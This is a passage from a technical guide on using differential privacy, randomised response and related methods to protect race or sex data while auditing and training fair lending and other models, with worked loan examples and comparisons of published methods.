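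A dishonest modeller could use the replies to learn an applicant's group. Suppose that 20% of applicants belong to group 1, and that the modeller submits invented predictions that are zero for everyone except one applicant. The covariance is then four times as large in absolute value if that applicant is in group 1 rather than group 0. By scaling the nonzero prediction so that the threshold falls between these two values, the modeller learns the applicant's group from a single reply.

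A data holder could also use the attribute to assess new applicants, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. Jagielski and colleagues show that using group membership at decision time can improve the trade-off between privacy, fairness and accuracy. However, US lenders may not treat applicants differently by race, and the decisions can also reveal an applicant's group. If the cut-off is 620 for group 0 and 600 for group 1, an applicant who scores 610 gets the loan only if she belongs to group 1. Anyone who knows her score and the decision then knows her group, however much noise went into choosing the cut-offs.

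Encryption doesn't keep a person's group private either, because the decision itself reveals it. Jagielski and colleagues also doubt that repeating an encrypted computation for every decision would be practical. A model that uses the attribute only during training avoids both difficulties.

### Giving the modeller randomised labels

With randomised group labels, the modeller receives one noised label per person and needs no further help. Applicants can randomise their own answers, so they don't need to trust anyone else with their true group, or a data holder who knows the true groups can randomise them once and hand over the noised labels. Further processing of the noised labels doesn't weaken differential privacy, so the modeller can train and compare any number of models without using more of the privacy budget. Under the other arrangements, each new question to the data holder uses some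 of the budget, and each new encrypted computation needs the other party's cooperation.

Randomising labels is convenient, but it makes estimates much less accurate. For 10,000 people at ε = 1, randomised labels give an estimate of the size of group 1 with a typical error of 96 people. If a data holder instead adds noise to the true total, the typical error is 1.4 people.

The noised labels are also a poor basis for decisions about individuals. A new applicant would need a new label, and at ε = 0.5 that label would be wrong 38% of the time. Using it to choose the applicant's cut-off would treat many people as members of the wrong group, and would raise the same legal objection as using their true group.

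### What noise does not hide

Even with noise, a modeller can still infer race from a proxy such as postcode. Suppose that group 1 makes up 20% of all applicants but 90% of the 200 who apply from one postcode. At ε = 0.5, the noise in the count of group 1 members averages two people in either direction, so the modeller can still tell that the share is about 90%. For an applicant from that postcode, the odds of belonging to group 1 rise from 1:4 to 9:1, a 36-fold increase. The modeller would have reached the same conclusion if she had refused to state her race.

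A smaller ε would do little about this unless it also destroyed the statistics that the fairness correction relies on. To keep the modeller from knowing anyone's race, the lender also has to withhold the postcode and other strong proxies, or the modeller has to work on encrypted features and never see the finished model.

### Protecting the attribute or the whole record

Attribute-level privacy is enough for a lender that already holds the rest of the record, but whole-record protection is needed when people outside the organisation will see the model, or when being in the dataset is itself sensitive. For example, if an HIV clinic publishes a model trained on its patients, someone who can tell that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

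*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines *feature differential privacy*, which covers a wide range of choices between these two. Let Ψ(x) be the part of a record x that may become public. The usual (ε, δ) guarantee then has to hold only for pairs of datasets that differ in one record, x in one and x′ in the other, with Ψ(x) = Ψ(x′).

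This is attribute-level privacy if Ψ(x) is everything except race, and whole-record protection if Ψ(x) is empty. Ψ(x) can also be a less detailed version of the data, such as an age band instead of a date of birth, or a blurred photograph.

The definition limits how well anyone can guess the hidden part. If someone could guess it with probability q from the public part alone, seeing the model raises this to at most e^ε · q + δ. At ε = 1, a 10% chance of success becomes at most about 27%. The limit does not apply to guesses about whether a person was in the dataset. The public part may also still identify someone. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that hiding the licence plate in a photograph of the Batmobile would not conceal who owns it.

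One method splits the model's training objective into a part that depends only on public features, which needs no noise, and a remainder that needs noise. Private training normally gains extra protection from using a random sample of records at each step, because an observer cannot tell whose records were used. Unnoised public features would reveal which records were sampled, so the method draws a separate sample for each part.

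The gains depend on how useful the public features are. On a dataset with 600 features, Mahloujifar and colleagues made 100 features and the outcome public, and accuracy rose by 10 to 20 percentage points over whole-record protection at every ε they tried. Their method reached 24.2% accuracy at ε = 4 and 46.8% at ε = 8, in a task with 100 possible answers. The improvement was smaller on advertising data, because the private features alone gave about 74% accuracy and adding the public ones raised it to 75%.

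They also trained image generators with blurred photographs as the public part, and scored them by how far the generated images were from real ones (lower is better). For animal faces at ε = 8, the score was 286.7 with whole-record protection, 101.9 with feature differential privacy and 25.2 with no privacy. Training on the blurred images alone gave 149.1, so the private details helped. With 3 million photographs of bedrooms, the score was 42.4 even at ε = 0.5, compared with 26.5 without privacy.

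None of these experiments measured fairness or treated race or sex as the hidden feature. A lender that hid only race would leave much more of each record public, so protecting privacy should degrade the model less. But the lender would use race to constrain the model, which the experiments did not try.

### Choosing the privacy budget

The budget ε is easiest to interpret as a limit on how far an observer's odds can move. If a person belongs to group 1 with probability p, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). With δ = 0, the contribution of that person's own entry is limited by

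e^(−ε) × odds before ≤ odds after ≤ e^ε × odds before

The table applies this to someone the observer thought was equally likely to be in either group, and to someone the observer thought had a 20% chance of being in group 1.

| Privacy budget ε | Largest factor by which the odds can change | A 50% chance becomes at most | A 20% chance ends up between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 13% and 29% |
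| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 8% and 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 1% and 83% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.01% and 99.9% |

At ε = 0.5, the observer gets weak evidence about someone's group. At ε = 3, the observer can become fairly confident about the group, and at ε = 8 the guarantee allows near certainty.

A data holder can also choose ε by working backwards from the highest probability it would let an observer reach. If the observer starts at 1/5 and should never exceed 1/3, the odds can rise from 1:4 to 1:2. That is a factor of 2, so ε can be at most ln 2, or about 0.7. This limit is the total across all releases that use the same people's data, so a data holder that expects to publish seven sets of results can use an ε of about 0.1 for each.

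The same ε exposes people more in practice when the data holder releases randomised labels than when it releases a noised total. Each randomised label shifts an observer's odds about that person's group by the full factor that ε allows, in one direction or the other. A noised total can shift the odds that far only if the observer already knows the group of everyone else in the count.

The budget must also leave the results accurate enough to use. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues cite findings by Zaccour and colleagues that noised totals gave reliable fairness measures at ε of about 0.5 with 1,000 people, and at about 0.05 with more than 5,000. This is consistent with the noise, which averages 2 people in the first case and 20 in the second, less than half a per cent of the sample in both. A data holder that releases only totals for large groups therefore has little reason to use ε = 3 or ε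 = 8. Budgets of that size are more common when training uses whole records many times.

Two systems with the same published ε may not give the same protection. The table assumes that neighbouring datasets differ by *replacing* one person's entry, which is the relevant comparison when the secret is whether someone belongs to group 0 or group 1. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that researchers usually report ε for *adding or removing* a record. Switching to the replacement definition can double ε, so a published value of 3 may allow the odds to change by a factor of e^6, or about 400, instead of e^3, or about 20.

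### Matching the arrangement to the situation

| Situation | Suitable arrangement | Whom people must trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The modeller needs only approval or error rates by group | Noised totals from a data holder | The data holder | Unreliable for very small groups |
| A compliance team holds the attribute and can train models | The team trains or corrects the model and adds noise | The compliance team | Each new request uses some of the privacy budget |
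| A compliance team holds the attribute but lacks modelling skill | Modellers train on encrypted data; the team adds noise before sharing the model | The compliance team | Slow, and modellers cannot inspect the data |
| People will not give their group to any single organisation | Secret shares, with noise added inside the calculation | Two or more organisations not to collude | Slow training, and depends on people volunteering |
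| The modeller must test many models without outside help | Randomised group labels | Nobody else, if people randomise their own answers | Much less accurate at the same ε |
| Being in the dataset is itself sensitive | Whole-record protection by a data holder | The data holder | More noise than protecting one attribute |
| The modeller holds features that strongly predict the attribute | Remove or encrypt those features as well as protecting the attribute | Depends on who holds the features | Less accurate models or slower training |

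## Releasing randomised group labels and recovering the true gap

An auditor who compares approval rates using randomised group labels will find a smaller gap than the real one. At ε = 1, the lender in the loan example would pass the four-fifths rule even though its true ratio is 0.67. The auditor can correct for this because the noise has a known distribution, but the corrected figure has a much larger margin of error.

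### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 to get honest answers to sensitive survey questions. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) describes a version that needs only a coin. Each participant tosses it in private and gives their true sex if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and answer "female" for heads or "male" for tails. The answer therefore matches their true sex three times in four, but nobody else can tell whether it does. If 35% of participants answer "female", the estimated share of women is 2 × 0.35 − 0.5 = 20%.

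A computer can use any probability instead of a coin's. With two groups, the randomised group label Z matches the true group A with probability

π = e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1)

and names the other group with probability 1 − π. Dividing one probability by the other gives e^ε, the largest factor that the privacy budget allows. The coin version has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

With k groups, the label is true with probability π = e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1), and is each of the other groups with probability ρ = 1 ÷ (e^ε + k − 1). More groups mean more wrong labels at the same ε. At ε = 1, 73% of labels are true with two groups but only 35% with six. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn applies the method to six categories of race and ethnicity. LinkedIn uses ε = 4.5, which changes only about 5% of labels, and relies mainly on encryption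 for protection.

Other methods can make better use of a small privacy budget when there are many groups. One of them, bit flipping, turns a person's group into a row of yes-or-no answers, one per group, and randomises each answer separately. *Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups* (2022) notes that bit flipping is typically more accurate than randomised response when ε is below 1, and less accurate when ε exceeds ln k, which is 1.8 for six groups.

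### How the noise shrinks the gap

The lender approves 60% of the 8,000 applicants in group 0 and 40% of the 2,000 in group 1. If a data holder randomises the applicants' group labels at ε = 1, the auditor can expect the following results.

| Label | People | Actually in group 1 | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 6,386 | 538 | 3,724 | 58.3% |
| Group 1 | 3,614 | 1,462 | 1,876 | 51.9% |

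Most people with the label "group 1" belong to group 0, because group 0 is four times as large and 27% of its members get the wrong label. The measured gap is therefore 6.4 points instead of 20, and the measured ratio is 51.9 ÷ 58.3 = 0.89, so a model that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

To derive the general formula, let q be the share of applicants in group 1. The share labelled as group 1 is

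P(Z = 1) = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)

Among the people with that label, a fraction πq ÷ P(Z = 1) really belong to group 1. Among the people labelled as group 0, the fraction is (1 − π)q ÷ P(Z = 0). Each measured approval rate is an average of the two true rates, weighted by these fractions, so the measured gap equals the true gap times the difference between the fractions. That difference simplifies to give

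measured gap = true gap × q(1 − q)(2π − 1) ÷ [P(Z = 1) P(Z = 0)]

In the example, the fractions are 40.5% and 8.4%, so the measured gap is 32% of the true one. The same formula gives a measured gap of 16.4 points at ε = 3. The ratio is then 0.72, so the lender's failure is visible. The lender would appear to pass at any ε below about 1.9.

The derivation assumes that once the auditor knows a person's true group, the label gives no further information about the decision:

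P(Ŷ = 1 | A, Z) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A)

Randomised response ensures this as long as the lender doesn't use the labels in its decisions. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022) points out that the flips are independent by design and that their probabilities are public. Neither is true of guesses based on surname or address. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, prove that under this assumption the gap between randomised groups is zero if and only if the true gap is zero. But a small measured gap doesn't imply a small true gap. In the example, each point of measured gap corresponds to about three points of true gap.

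The assumption fails if the lender uses the labels. Suppose it closes the measured gap by approving 232 more of the people labelled as group 1, chosen at random from those it had rejected. The approval rate is now 58.3% for both labels. But many of the extra loans went to members of group 0, and most of group 1's rejected applicants still have no loan. The true approval rates are 61.4% for group 0 and 45.8% for group 1, a gap of 15.6 points. No correction can reveal this gap, because scaling up a measured gap of zero still gives zero.

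### Reversing the noise

The auditor can recover the true counts by subtracting the labels that noise alone would produce. If nobody belonged to group 1, a fraction 1 − π of all applicants would still get its label, and each actual member raises the expected number by 2π − 1. The estimated size of group 1 is therefore

[number labelled 1 − (1 − π) × number of applicants] ÷ (2π − 1)

The same formula, applied only to approved applicants, estimates how many members of group 1 the lender approved. In the example, the estimated size of group 1 is (3,614 − 0.269 × 10,000) ÷ 0.462 ≈ 2,000, and the estimated number of approved members is (1,876 − 0.269 × 5,600) ÷ 0.462 ≈ 800. The estimated approval rate is therefore 800 ÷ 2,000 = 40%, which matches the true rate.

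Each estimated count is correct on average over repeated randomisations. The rate is a ratio of two such estimates, so it has a small bias that disappears as the sample grows. For k groups, the auditor replaces 1 − π with ρ, and 2π − 1 with π − ρ.

Mozannar and colleagues get the same estimates as the subtraction above by inverting the matrix of flip probabilities, which has one row and one column per group, and multiplying the inverse by the labelled counts. The inverse has (π + k − 2) ÷ (kπ − 1) on its diagonal and (π − 1) ÷ (kπ − 1) elsewhere. Their formula for how two-group gaps shrink also matches the one derived here.

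Auditors often weight decisions by the probability of group membership when they use BISG estimates, as Osoba and colleagues do at LinkedIn, but weighting cannot replace this correction. In the loan example, an auditor would count everyone labelled as group 1 as 40.5% of a member of group 1, and everyone labelled as group 0 as 8.4%. The resulting gap is 3.0 points, less than half of what the auditor would get by taking the labels at face value. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) proves that weighting understates a gap whenever decisions among people with the same probability of membership still favour the group they favour overall.

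### What the correction costs in precision

To undo the shrinkage, the auditor divides the measured gap by 0.32, which multiplies its random error by about three. With labels at ε = 1, the standard error rises from 1.2 to 3.2 points, if the auditor knows the group's share of applicants. The variance grows by a factor of roughly

P(Z = 1) P(Z = 0) ÷ [q(1 − q)(2π − 1)²]

which is about 7 at ε = 1, as if the sample were seven times smaller.

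| Privacy budget ε | Measured gap (points) | Measured ratio | Standard error after correction (points) | Number of true labels that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.94 | 6.3 | 400 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.89 | 3.2 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 0.79 | 1.8 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 16.4 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 7,300 |

At ε = 1, estimating the group's share from the same labels raises the standard error only from 3.2 to 3.3 points.

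Mozannar and colleagues give an error bound for their estimator that holds for any model, but it is far too loose to use as a margin of error. With 10,000 applicants, ε = 1, and 10% of applicants in the smallest combination of group and outcome, their 95% bound on the error for equalized odds is about 1,700 percentage points. Reducing the bound to 10 points would require nearly 300 million applicants. The bound correctly shows that the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but an auditor needs a standard error or a simulation to find out how large the error is.

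Hiding the outcome as well as the group requires many more people. Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, studied models that run on people's phones, where each phone reports a randomised group and a randomised score for how well the model works. For scores between −1 and 1, they calculated the privacy budget needed to measure the gap between two groups to within 0.1 with 99% probability. One method needed ε = 1.86 with 100,000 people and ε = 0.63 with a million. Their experiments suggest that these figures are conservative.

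### Equalized odds and several groups

For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the auditor applies the same correction separately to people who repaid and people who defaulted. Each calculation uses a smaller sample and its own value of q.

Suppose that outcomes were known for everyone in the loan example, including rejected applicants, and that the lender's decisions broke down as follows.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | True gap (points) | Standard error, true labels | Standard error, ε = 1 |
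|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay: approved | 4,200 of 5,600 (75%) | 660 of 1,200 (55%) | 20 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Would default: approved | 600 of 2,400 (25%) | 140 of 800 (17.5%) | 7.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

An auditor with the true labels would easily detect both gaps. With randomised labels, the gap in true positive rates is still clear, but the 95% interval for the gap in false positive rates runs from about −1 to 16 points, so the auditor could not say whether the lender satisfied that half of equalized odds.

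With several groups, the measured approval rate for a label is a weighted average of that group's true rate and the overall rate. The smaller the group, the closer its measured rate is to the overall rate. With six groups at ε = 1, the true rate of a group that makes up 2% of applicants gets only 3% of the weight in its measured rate. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025) proves that randomised response never widens the largest gap in historical outcomes between groups, however many groups there are. The same argument applies to a model's decisions.

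Corrected estimates can instead overstate the gap. Auditors often report the largest difference between any two groups, and random errors in the corrected rates inflate it. If a lender treated six equally large groups identically, the largest corrected difference among 10,000 applicants at ε = 1 would average about 14 percentage points. An auditor can avoid this by comparing each group with everyone else and widening the confidence intervals to allow for the number of comparisons.

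Combining groups before randomising also reduces the error. For a group of 2,000 among 10,000 applicants, the corrected approval rate has a standard error of 4.4 points when the labels distinguish six groups and 2.7 points when they record only whether someone belongs to that group. *Alpha and Prejudice* suggests using two-way labels like these when it is clear which group needs protection. But the auditor then learns nothing about differences among the other groups, and asking a separate question about each group would use more of the privacy budget.

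### When the correction gives the wrong answer

The correction works only if the auditor knows the flip probabilities. If the data holder randomised at ε = 1 but the auditor assumes ε = 3, the corrected gap in the loan example is 7 points instead of 20. The flip probabilities may also differ between groups. To make models trained on the labels fairer, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh designed a method that shrinks the gap in the data as much as possible for a given privacy budget. It gives members of the larger group a label at random, and at ε = 1 it labels 82% of the smaller group correctly. An auditor who assumed ordinary randomised response would calculate a gap of 9.5 points.

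Both mistakes also distort the estimated group sizes. The auditor would estimate group 1's share of applicants at 35% in the first case and 64% in the second, when the true share is 20%. The estimate is therefore worth checking against an independent figure. A data holder who knows the true groups could supply one by publishing a noised total for group 1. Even at ε = 0.1, that total would typically be off by only 14 people in 10,000.

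If the auditor knows the true share and the flips are symmetric, they can work out an unreported flip rate from 2π − 1 = (P(Z = 1) − 0.5) ÷ (q − 0.5). This doesn't work for two groups of equal size, such as men and women in many datasets, because symmetric noise leaves the labels split evenly whatever the flip rate.

Randomised response can't correct answers that were already false. Juarez and Korolova note that members of stigmatised groups may give a false group if they don't feel protected, and argue that randomisation reduces the incentive to lie because anyone can attribute their answer to the noise. The size of the error depends on who misreports. If a tenth of group 1 claimed to belong to group 0, regardless of their loan decisions, the corrected gap would fall only from 20 to 19.5 points. If a twentieth of group 0 claimed to belong to group 1, it would fall to 16.7 points, because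 those 400 people would make up a sixth of everyone reporting group 1.

Errors are more harmful when they are related to the decisions, as they can be if the data holder randomises BISG estimates instead of people's own answers. Elzayn and colleagues show how to test for this with a small subset of people whose true group is known. The auditor checks whether the estimated probabilities still correlate with the decisions within each true group, and whether true group still correlates with the decisions among people with the same estimated probability. If both correlations have the same sign, the true gap lies between two figures that the auditor can compute for the whole dataset, one by weighting decisions by probability and the other by regressing decisions on probability. In voter records, these bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods.

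Some people don't report their group at all. At LinkedIn, only about 6% of US members have reported their race or ethnicity. When Osoba and colleagues tried to adjust for who chose to answer, their estimates had the right direction but an unreliable size. Mozannar and colleagues show that missing answers do no harm if, within each group, answering is unrelated to the decision. For equalized odds, answering only has to be unrelated to the decision among people of the same group with the same outcome.

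An audit that collects answers after the decision can easily break this condition. Suppose 60% of the rejected applicants in group 1 answer, compared with 90% of the lender's other applicants. The approval rate among group 1's respondents is then 50%, and the measured gap halves to 10 points. The auditor can get a warning without using group labels by comparing the response rates of approved and rejected applicants, which here are 90% and 82%. Asking before the decision would reduce the problem.

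### Small groups and impossible values

The correction can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of approved applicants, because the noise depends on the size of the whole sample even when the group is small. For example, a lender might have 10,000 applicants, including a group of 200, and approve 40% of the group and 60% of everyone else. At ε = 1, the corrected number of approved members should be 80, but its random error is typically 74, so it would be negative about one time in seven.

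Mozannar and colleagues adjust impossible rates so that none is negative and they add up to 100%. This is a mistake, because approval rates for different groups don't have to add up to 100%. The adjustment would change corrected rates of 90% and 70% to 60% and 40%, keeping the gap at 20 points but lowering the ratio from 0.78 to 0.67. They note that measuring differences doesn't require the adjustment. An auditor who needs valid rates can instead limit each one separately to between 0 and 100%, but should also publish the original figures, because limited values are biased when averaged across audits.

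An impossible value usually means that the group is too small for the privacy budget, though a wrong flip rate can also cause one. Auditors commonly set a minimum group size, but a minimum chosen for true labels is far too low for randomised labels. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) excludes groups with fewer than 25 people. With true labels, an approval rate of 40% in a group of 25 has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With labels randomised at ε = 1, a group among 10,000 applicants would need about 520 members for the same precision.

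Combinations of attributes reach this limit quickly. Six racial categories and two sexes make 12 groups, and at ε = 1 only 20% of the randomised labels are true. Even true labels may not reliably identify the worst-off combination. Tomar reran audits with complete labels, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sampled records. The combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy changed in 58% of comparisons.

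### What interval to report

An interval around the uncorrected gap is misleading because it is narrow and centred on the wrong value. In the loan example at ε = 1, it runs from 4.4 to 8.4 points, far below the true gap of 20. The 95% interval for the corrected gap runs from 13.5 to 26.5 points when the group's share is estimated from the labels.

A convenient way to calculate such an interval is the *bootstrap*, which Osoba and colleagues use at LinkedIn. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, and recalculates the result. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For randomised labels, each repetition has to redo the whole correction, including the estimate of the group's share, so that the interval accounts for chance in both who applied and whose label changed. The auditor doesn't need new labels from the data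 holder.

The interval should be for the gap itself. LinkedIn's system instead calculates one for each group and reports a disparity only if they don't all overlap. This test is stricter than usual. When two rates have equal and independent errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only once the gap reaches about 2.8 times its standard error, rather than the usual 2. Treating the errors of two corrected rates as independent, on the other hand, makes the interval for the gap too narrow, because a flipped label that lowers one group's estimated rate tends to raise the other's. For the loan gap, assuming independence would give a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 3.3.

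The auditor also needs to compute a separate interval for the four-fifths ratio. At ε = 1, a typical interval for the lender would run from 0.57 to 0.78. Its upper end is just below 0.8, so the audit would show that the lender fails the rule. Because the noise varies, the interval would include 0.8 in about a third of such audits. The auditor should then report that the test was inconclusive, not that the lender passed.

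## Training a model on randomised group labels

Modellers can use randomised labels during training to make a model treat groups alike, in which case the finished model doesn't need anyone's label. They can also use the label as one of the model's inputs. Noise has opposite effects in these two cases. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) trained neural networks on Adult and Compas with labels randomised at privacy budgets between 0.5 and 5. In ordinary networks, more noise narrowed the gaps between groups because the networks could learn less from the label. In networks trained to remove bias, more noise widened the gaps because the correction depends on knowing who belongs to which group.

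### Why an uncorrected constraint is too loose

Suppose the lender in the loan example trains a new model and requires the groups' approval rates to be within 2 points of each other. If it checks this on labels randomised at ε = 1, the true gap can reach 6.2 points, because the noise shrinks the measured gap to 32% of the true gap. At ε = 0.5, the true gap can reach 12.5 points. If the lender applies the same 2-point tolerance to equalized odds at ε = 1, the groups' true positive rates can differ by 6.8 points and their false positive rates by 5.5 points.

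The lender can compensate by tightening the tolerance to 0.64 points. But with 10,000 applicants, chance alone typically moves the gap between the randomised groups by about 1 point, so the lender can't tell whether a model really meets the tighter limit. Flexible models make this worse because, with enough candidates, some will meet the limit only by chance fitting this particular set of flipped labels, and they may still treat the true groups very differently.

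### A two-step learner

Mozannar and colleagues designed a training method for equalized odds that deals with both problems. It splits the data in half and uses the first half to train a model that takes only the applicants' other features. The method trains a classifier, measures the gaps in its error rates between the randomised groups, and trains another classifier with higher penalties for the mistakes that cause the largest gaps. After many rounds, the model consists of all these classifiers and picks one at random for each applicant.

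The second step uses the other half of the data to adjust this model's decisions. With two groups, it chooses four probabilities of final approval, one for each combination of the first model's decision and the applicant's randomised label. Write p(ŷ, z) for the probability given decision ŷ and label z. Someone in group a with first decision ŷ then gets approved with probability

π × p(ŷ, a) + (1 − π) × p(ŷ, the other group)

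because their label is true with probability π. The first model ignores the labels, so the method can estimate its true error rates in each group by reversing the noise, as an auditor would. It then searches for the four probabilities that make the fewest mistakes while satisfying equalized odds between the true groups.

The loan example shows how many extra loans this adjustment can require, using demographic parity for simplicity. At ε = 1, the lender has rejected 1,738 people labelled as group 1. If it approves 60% of them at random, the approval rate rises to 66.5% in both true groups. That takes 1,050 extra loans, about half of which go to mislabelled members of group 0. With true labels, the lender could have matched the rates with 400 extra loans, all to group 1. Below ε = 0.4, even approving everyone labelled as group 1 would not close the gap, so the lender would also have to turn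 down some people labelled as group 0.

An auditor who used the same labels would badly misjudge the adjusted model. The approval rate is now 81% for people labelled as group 1 and 58% for people labelled as group 0, although the true groups have equal rates. Correcting for the noise makes the error worse, estimating an approval rate of 123% for group 1, because the correction assumes that decisions don't depend on the labels. The auditor would need the true groups or newly randomised labels, which would use more of the privacy budget.

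Mozannar and colleagues prove guarantees for both steps. With k groups, the effect of the noise enters through a penalty

C = (e^ε + k − 2) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

For two groups, C is 1.6 at ε = 1, 2.5 at ε = 0.5 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1. After the first step, the bound on the model's error doesn't depend on ε, but the bound on its unfairness is proportional to C and grows with the model's complexity. Complexity here means how easily that type of model can fit random noise. After the second step, the bound on unfairness no longer depends on complexity, but the bound on error now depends on C. The adjustment therefore trades accuracy for fairness, and the loss of accuracy grows as ε falls.

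The bound on the final model's unfairness is proportional to C² divided by the square root of the number of people. Keeping the same bound when ε falls from 1 to 0.5 would therefore take about seven times as many people. This bound, like the same paper's bound for audits, is far too loose to predict the size of the gap in practice.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute and logistic regression as the model. The two-step model was fairer than the first-step model at every privacy budget they tried, but less accurate, and its accuracy improved as ε rose. The first-step model lost accuracy only when there was little noise, because with more noise the constraint was so loose that it hardly affected the model. This is the problem the 2-point tolerance illustrates.

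US lenders probably cannot use the second step, because it treats applicants differently according to a label derived from their race or sex. It also requires a randomised label from every new applicant. The first step avoids both problems because it uses the labels only in training, although many firms read the law as forbidding that too. The first step's guarantee is most useful for simple models trained on a lot of data, and the lender still has to tighten the tolerance to allow for the noise.

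### Adding a few true labels

Some people may be willing to give their true group. FairSP, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, combines a small number of true labels with a larger number of randomised ones, and produces a model that doesn't need the label for its decisions. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict the randomised label from a person's other features.
2. Apply it to the people whose true group is known, and average its predictions within each group to estimate how often the noise flips a label.
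3. Use these flip rates and both sets of labels to train a second classifier, the *corrector*, which predicts the true group.
4. Replace the randomised labels with the corrector's predictions.
5. Train the final model together with two *adversaries*, networks that try to recover the true and the corrected labels from its internal representation of each person. The model learns to predict the outcome while making the adversaries fail.

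In the main experiments, 20% of the people in the training data gave true group labels. Chen and colleagues used the Adult, Compas and MEPS datasets. MEPS is a set of US medical surveys, and the task is to predict how much care people use. The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, with the other group labels randomised at ε = 1.

| Method | Adult (sex) | Compas (race) | MEPS (race) |
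|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 5.3 | 12.9 | 4.7 |
| Sensitive attribute deleted | 4.1 | 12.2 | 4.6 |
| Adversarial training, true labels only | 4.1 | 12.3 | 4.4 |
| Adversarial training, all labels, no correction | 3.2 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| FairSP | 1.3 | 11.7 | 2.3 |

FairSP had the smallest gap on all three datasets, and its accuracy was within a percentage point of the ordinary model's. On Compas, however, the improvement over deleting race was half a point, less than the typical variation between the five runs. On MEPS, the F1 score, which measures how well a model identifies the positive cases, fell from 48.6 to 44.4. Part of the smaller gap on MEPS may arise because the model identifies heavy users of care less well in every group.

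It is also unclear how much the true labels contribute. On Adult at ε = 0.5, the gaps stayed fairly stable when Chen and colleagues reduced the share of true labels to 0.02%, or about five people, which is too few for a good estimate of how often labels flip.

The method's second step, estimating the flip rates of randomised response, looks unnecessary because these rates are public. It can also introduce errors, because the estimate is correct only if people's other features determine their group. Chen and colleagues argue that this generally holds, but it clearly doesn't in Compas, where Ceccon and colleagues could predict race only at an AUC of 0.69. When it doesn't hold, the estimated flip rate will be too high. A data holder can avoid this by giving the modeller the true rate.

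FairSP also weakens privacy in practice. People who give their true label have no protection for it. For everyone else, the formal guarantee still holds because the corrector only processes labels that are already randomised. But the corrector guesses each person's group from their other features, and its guesses may be much more accurate than the randomised labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy doesn't fully protect against this kind of inference.

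### When the label is a model input

*A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (Makhlouf and Arcolezi, 2024) analyses models that take the sensitive attribute as an input and are trained without any attempt to make them fair. It compares a model trained on true group labels with one trained on randomised group labels. Both receive the person's true group when they make decisions. The paper assumes that each model predicts whichever outcome was more common in its training data among people with the same features and group label.

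Suppose some past borrowers all had the same income and credit history. In group 0, 30 more of them repaid than defaulted, while in group 1, 10 more defaulted than repaid. A model trained on the true groups approves every applicant with that income and credit history in group 0 and none in group 1.

Randomising the labels mixes the two surpluses. Among people labelled as group 1, the expected surplus is

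π × (−10) + (1 − π) × 30 = 30 − 40π

This is zero or more when π is at most 0.75, so e^ε must be at most 3 and ε at most about 1.1. Among people labelled as group 0, the expected surplus is 40π − 10, which is always positive because π is more than a half. At ε = 2 the surpluses are 25 and −5, so the model still rejects group 1. At ε = 1 they are 19 and 1, so it approves everyone.

The noise can never make the model approve group 1 and reject group 0. That would require a larger surplus among people labelled as group 1, but the surplus is always larger among people labelled as group 0, here by 40 × (2π − 1). Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove in general that, among people with the same other features, randomising the label in training can leave the gap between the groups unchanged or remove it, but can't reverse it.

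Noise can make decisions more equal without making them better. If the surpluses had been 10 and −30, the same amount of noise would have led the model to reject both groups. This seems to have happened in Makhlouf and Arcolezi's experiment on Compas, where the favourable outcome is a low risk score. As the noise increased, the rate of favourable predictions stayed the same for Black defendants and fell for other defendants. In Adult, the rate rose from 91% to 93% for women and did not change for men.

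The result also treats any difference between people who have the same features but belong to different groups as something to remove. That makes sense if the historical outcomes are biased. If they are accurate, the lender in the first example now lends to some people in group 1, most of whom will default. A hospital model that uses sex to predict disease could miss a real difference in risk for the same reason.

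### When the overall gap can grow

The gap between groups can shrink among people with the same features without shrinking overall. Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove that the demographic parity gap also moves towards zero, and never past it, under two further conditions. The other features must be independent of the sensitive attribute, so none can act as a proxy for it. And the data must not favour one group at some values of the features and the other group at others.

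With proxies, the overall gap can change direction and even grow. Makhlouf and Arcolezi give an example with two groups of equal size and a feature with three levels. Both models reject everyone at the lowest level and approve everyone at the highest, so they can differ only at the middle level.

| | Favoured group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group at the middle level | 40% | 88% |
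| Share of those people with a favourable outcome | 85% | 39% |
| Approval rate, model trained on true labels | 46% | 6% |
| Approval rate, model trained on labels with ε below about 0.3 | 46% | 94% |

With enough noise, the model approves everyone at the middle level, which includes most of the group it used to reject. When Makhlouf and Arcolezi trained models on such data, a 39-point gap in favour of one group became a 46-point gap in favour of the other.

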